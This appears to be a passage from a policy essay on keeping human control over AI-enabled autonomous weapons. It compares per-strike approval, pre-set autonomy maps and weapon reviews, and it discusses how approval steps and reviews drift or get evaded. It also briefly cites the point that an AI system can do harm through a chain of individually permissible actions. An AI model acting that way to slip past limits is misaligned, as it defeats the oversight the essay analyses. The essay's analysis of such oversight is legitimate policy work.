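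Suppose a swarm finds ten possible targets in a minute, and its operator has time to examine four and rejects one. With a person on the loop, the swarm attacks unless the operator objects, so it attacks nine targets, six of which nobody has examined. If it must wait for authorization, it attacks only the three the operator approved. The army loses the chance to attack the six unexamined targets, and heavy jamming could prevent it from attacking any of the ten by blocking every authorization.

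Oktenli proposes varying the rule with the stakes. A drone could reposition itself freely, but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. Someone would have to list which strikes count as high-stakes, and writing that list would be the real decision about delegation. An army frustrated by missed targets could shorten the list a little at a time without any weapon breaking the rule.

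### The case against approving each strike

A five-second window and a mandatory pause are both based on the assumption that a person improves the decision. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argued in its journal War Room that in a fast, intense war a person may make it worse. They compared the officer to two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt in an episode of the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. When the belt speeds up, the women eat some of the chocolates and hide others in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, so she orders the belt to go faster.

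Hill and Gerras argue that officers facing too many decisions would improvise. The officers might approve targets in bundles, accept whatever the software recommends, or change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Drones and targets keep moving, so each delay makes the next decision more out of date. The army would attack more slowly and make worse decisions, with only an illusion of control. A machine designed to make the whole decision, and to give weight to human life, might choose more humanely than a hurried officer using software built only to advise.

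This argument is hard to rebut when the enemy sets the pace, as with incoming missiles, but it is weaker for a planned bombing campaign. In Gaza and on the first day of the war in Iran, the attacking armies largely controlled the pace, and they could have struck most buildings a day later. Hill and Gerras also reason from psychology and the reports about Lavender, without comparing the results of similar forces that did and did not require approval. If they are right, though, a government should announce that people will no longer approve certain strikes, because keeping an approval step that has stopped working would only hide the change.

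### Deciding before the drones leave

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, agrees that a rushed approval only launders the machine's judgment "through a human signature". In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells and set a limit on autonomy in each for a fixed period. A drone certified to recognize tanks could attack them by itself in an empty cell, but would need a higher rating or a person's approval in a cell with a hospital. The drone would carry the map and a clock so that it could obey the limits without a radio link. When the period ended, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

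The idea has some precedent, since armies already mark areas where they forbid fire or allow it only at certain times. After a bad strike, investigators could find out who had drawn the cell, when, and on what information. If someone had instead approved each strike in a few seconds, investigators may learn who approved it but find no reasoning behind the decision.

The difficulty is the amount of work. Carey cites an estimate that drones make movement close to suicidal within about 25 kilometers of the front on each side. Along 1,000 kilometers of front, the enemy's side of that zone would contain 25,000 cells of one square kilometer. If staff renewed each cell every six hours, they would make 100,000 decisions a day. At one minute each, those decisions would take almost 1,700 hours. Cells of 100 square kilometers would require only 1,000 decisions a day, but many would contain villages.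 Carey expects that AI will eventually draft the maps and people will approve them. A tired officer could approve those drafts as quickly as target lists, and each signature might cover dozens of strikes.

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends early decisions on more general grounds (Wood 2026). Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature even after leaving the room. Similarly, a crew whose weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer can keep control by sending it at night, away from farms and building sites. Wood distinguishes the "firing loop", in which a weapon follows its rules, from the "policy loop", in which people set those rules, and argues that control over the policy loop is what matters. If people had to control every attack directly, armies would have to give up many missile defenses that few people object to.

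His argument assumes that armies act in good faith and that the weapon doesn't keep learning after launch. Good faith is a fair assumption in a discussion of ethics, but it doesn't prevent drift, because officials can loosen the rules in the policy loop a little every month and mean well each time.

Whether an earlier decision is also an explicit one depends mostly on how narrow it is. One major might sign an order to attack tanks on a certain road between two and four on Tuesday morning, while another signs an order to attack military vehicles in the eastern sector until further notice. Both decided in advance and are responsible. The first can explain what she expected the weapon to hit and why she thought the road would be clear of civilians. If the second order leads to a strike on a school bus three weeks later, the file will contain little more than a target category and a signature.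 The file will probably also be secret, so outsiders would find this choice harder to see than an approval given at the time of the strike.

Even the first order is a decision about only one road. Someone senior still has to decide that the army will accept such orders instead of approving each target. An army would make that decision openly if it adopted Carey's maps as official doctrine, but not if it let units start using them for convenience.

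### When no update counts as a new weapon

The proposals would apply to some changes and miss others.

| Change | Who would have to decide? |
|---|---|
| Review time falls from ten minutes to 21 seconds | Nobody, under the five-second rule or either definition |
| A targeting program begins ordering strikes by itself | Senior officials, under CSIS's definition |
| A drone begins searching an area for its own targets | Senior officials under the current directive, and whoever draws the map under Carey's scheme |
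| An update teaches the drone to recognize trucks as well as tanks | Senior officials, but only if trucks fall outside the original approval |
| The search area grows a little with each update | Whoever draws each new map, without having to look at the first |

The last two changes would arrive as software updates. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

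Such a review produces a decision before anyone uses the weapon. But the lawyers decide whether an army can lawfully use it, not whether a machine should choose the targets. The state reviews its own weapons, and the protocol doesn't require it to publish the result.

The word "new" creates a further gap. Suppose lawyers approve a drone that finishes attacks on vehicles its pilot has picked, and a series of updates then turns it into one that searches an area for its own targets. Lawyers who saw only the first and last versions would probably call them different weapons, but the engineers can describe each update as an improvement to an already approved weapon.

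The remedy is to review the cumulative change. If the drone may at first search ten square kilometers and each update expands that area by 40 percent, six updates would bring it to 75 square kilometers. A rule that required review of any single increase above 50 percent would never apply. A rule that required review whenever the area was more than double what officials last approved would apply at the third update, when the area reached 27 square kilometers, and again at the sixth. Reviewers would also need to see the original version, because otherwise they would compare the sixth update only with the 27 square kilometers approved at the third.

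Officials could apply the same test to the kinds of target, the time a weapon may operate alone, and the seconds an officer spends on each approval. To do that, they would need a good description of the starting point. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants suppliers to provide a similar description before they win a contract, listing what a system can do, how it fails and which uses it is not certified for.

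Soldiers would object, with good reason, that new Russian devices appear in Ukraine every few weeks, so a three-month review could leave a unit with software that no longer worked. A review could also delay updates that make a weapon safer, such as those that help it recognize ambulances. Officials could let such fixes through at once and review only changes in what the weapon may choose. But better recognition is usually the reason for giving a weapon more freedom, so the two kinds of change will often come in the same update.

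People could also get around the rule. A program office might rename the altered drone so that the comparison started again from zero, or split a change among the drone, the targeting software and the map so that each stayed under its own limit. Oktenli describes a similar problem within a single mission, where an AI system can do harm through a series of actions that each look permissible. Reviewers would therefore have to compare the whole kill chain with the one they first approved.

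Approvals that expired after a year would help, because the delegation would then end if officials did nothing. But renewal can become a habit. Under American law, national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. A renewal form for a weapon could at least show the original approval beside the current one and require a named official to sign off on any differences.
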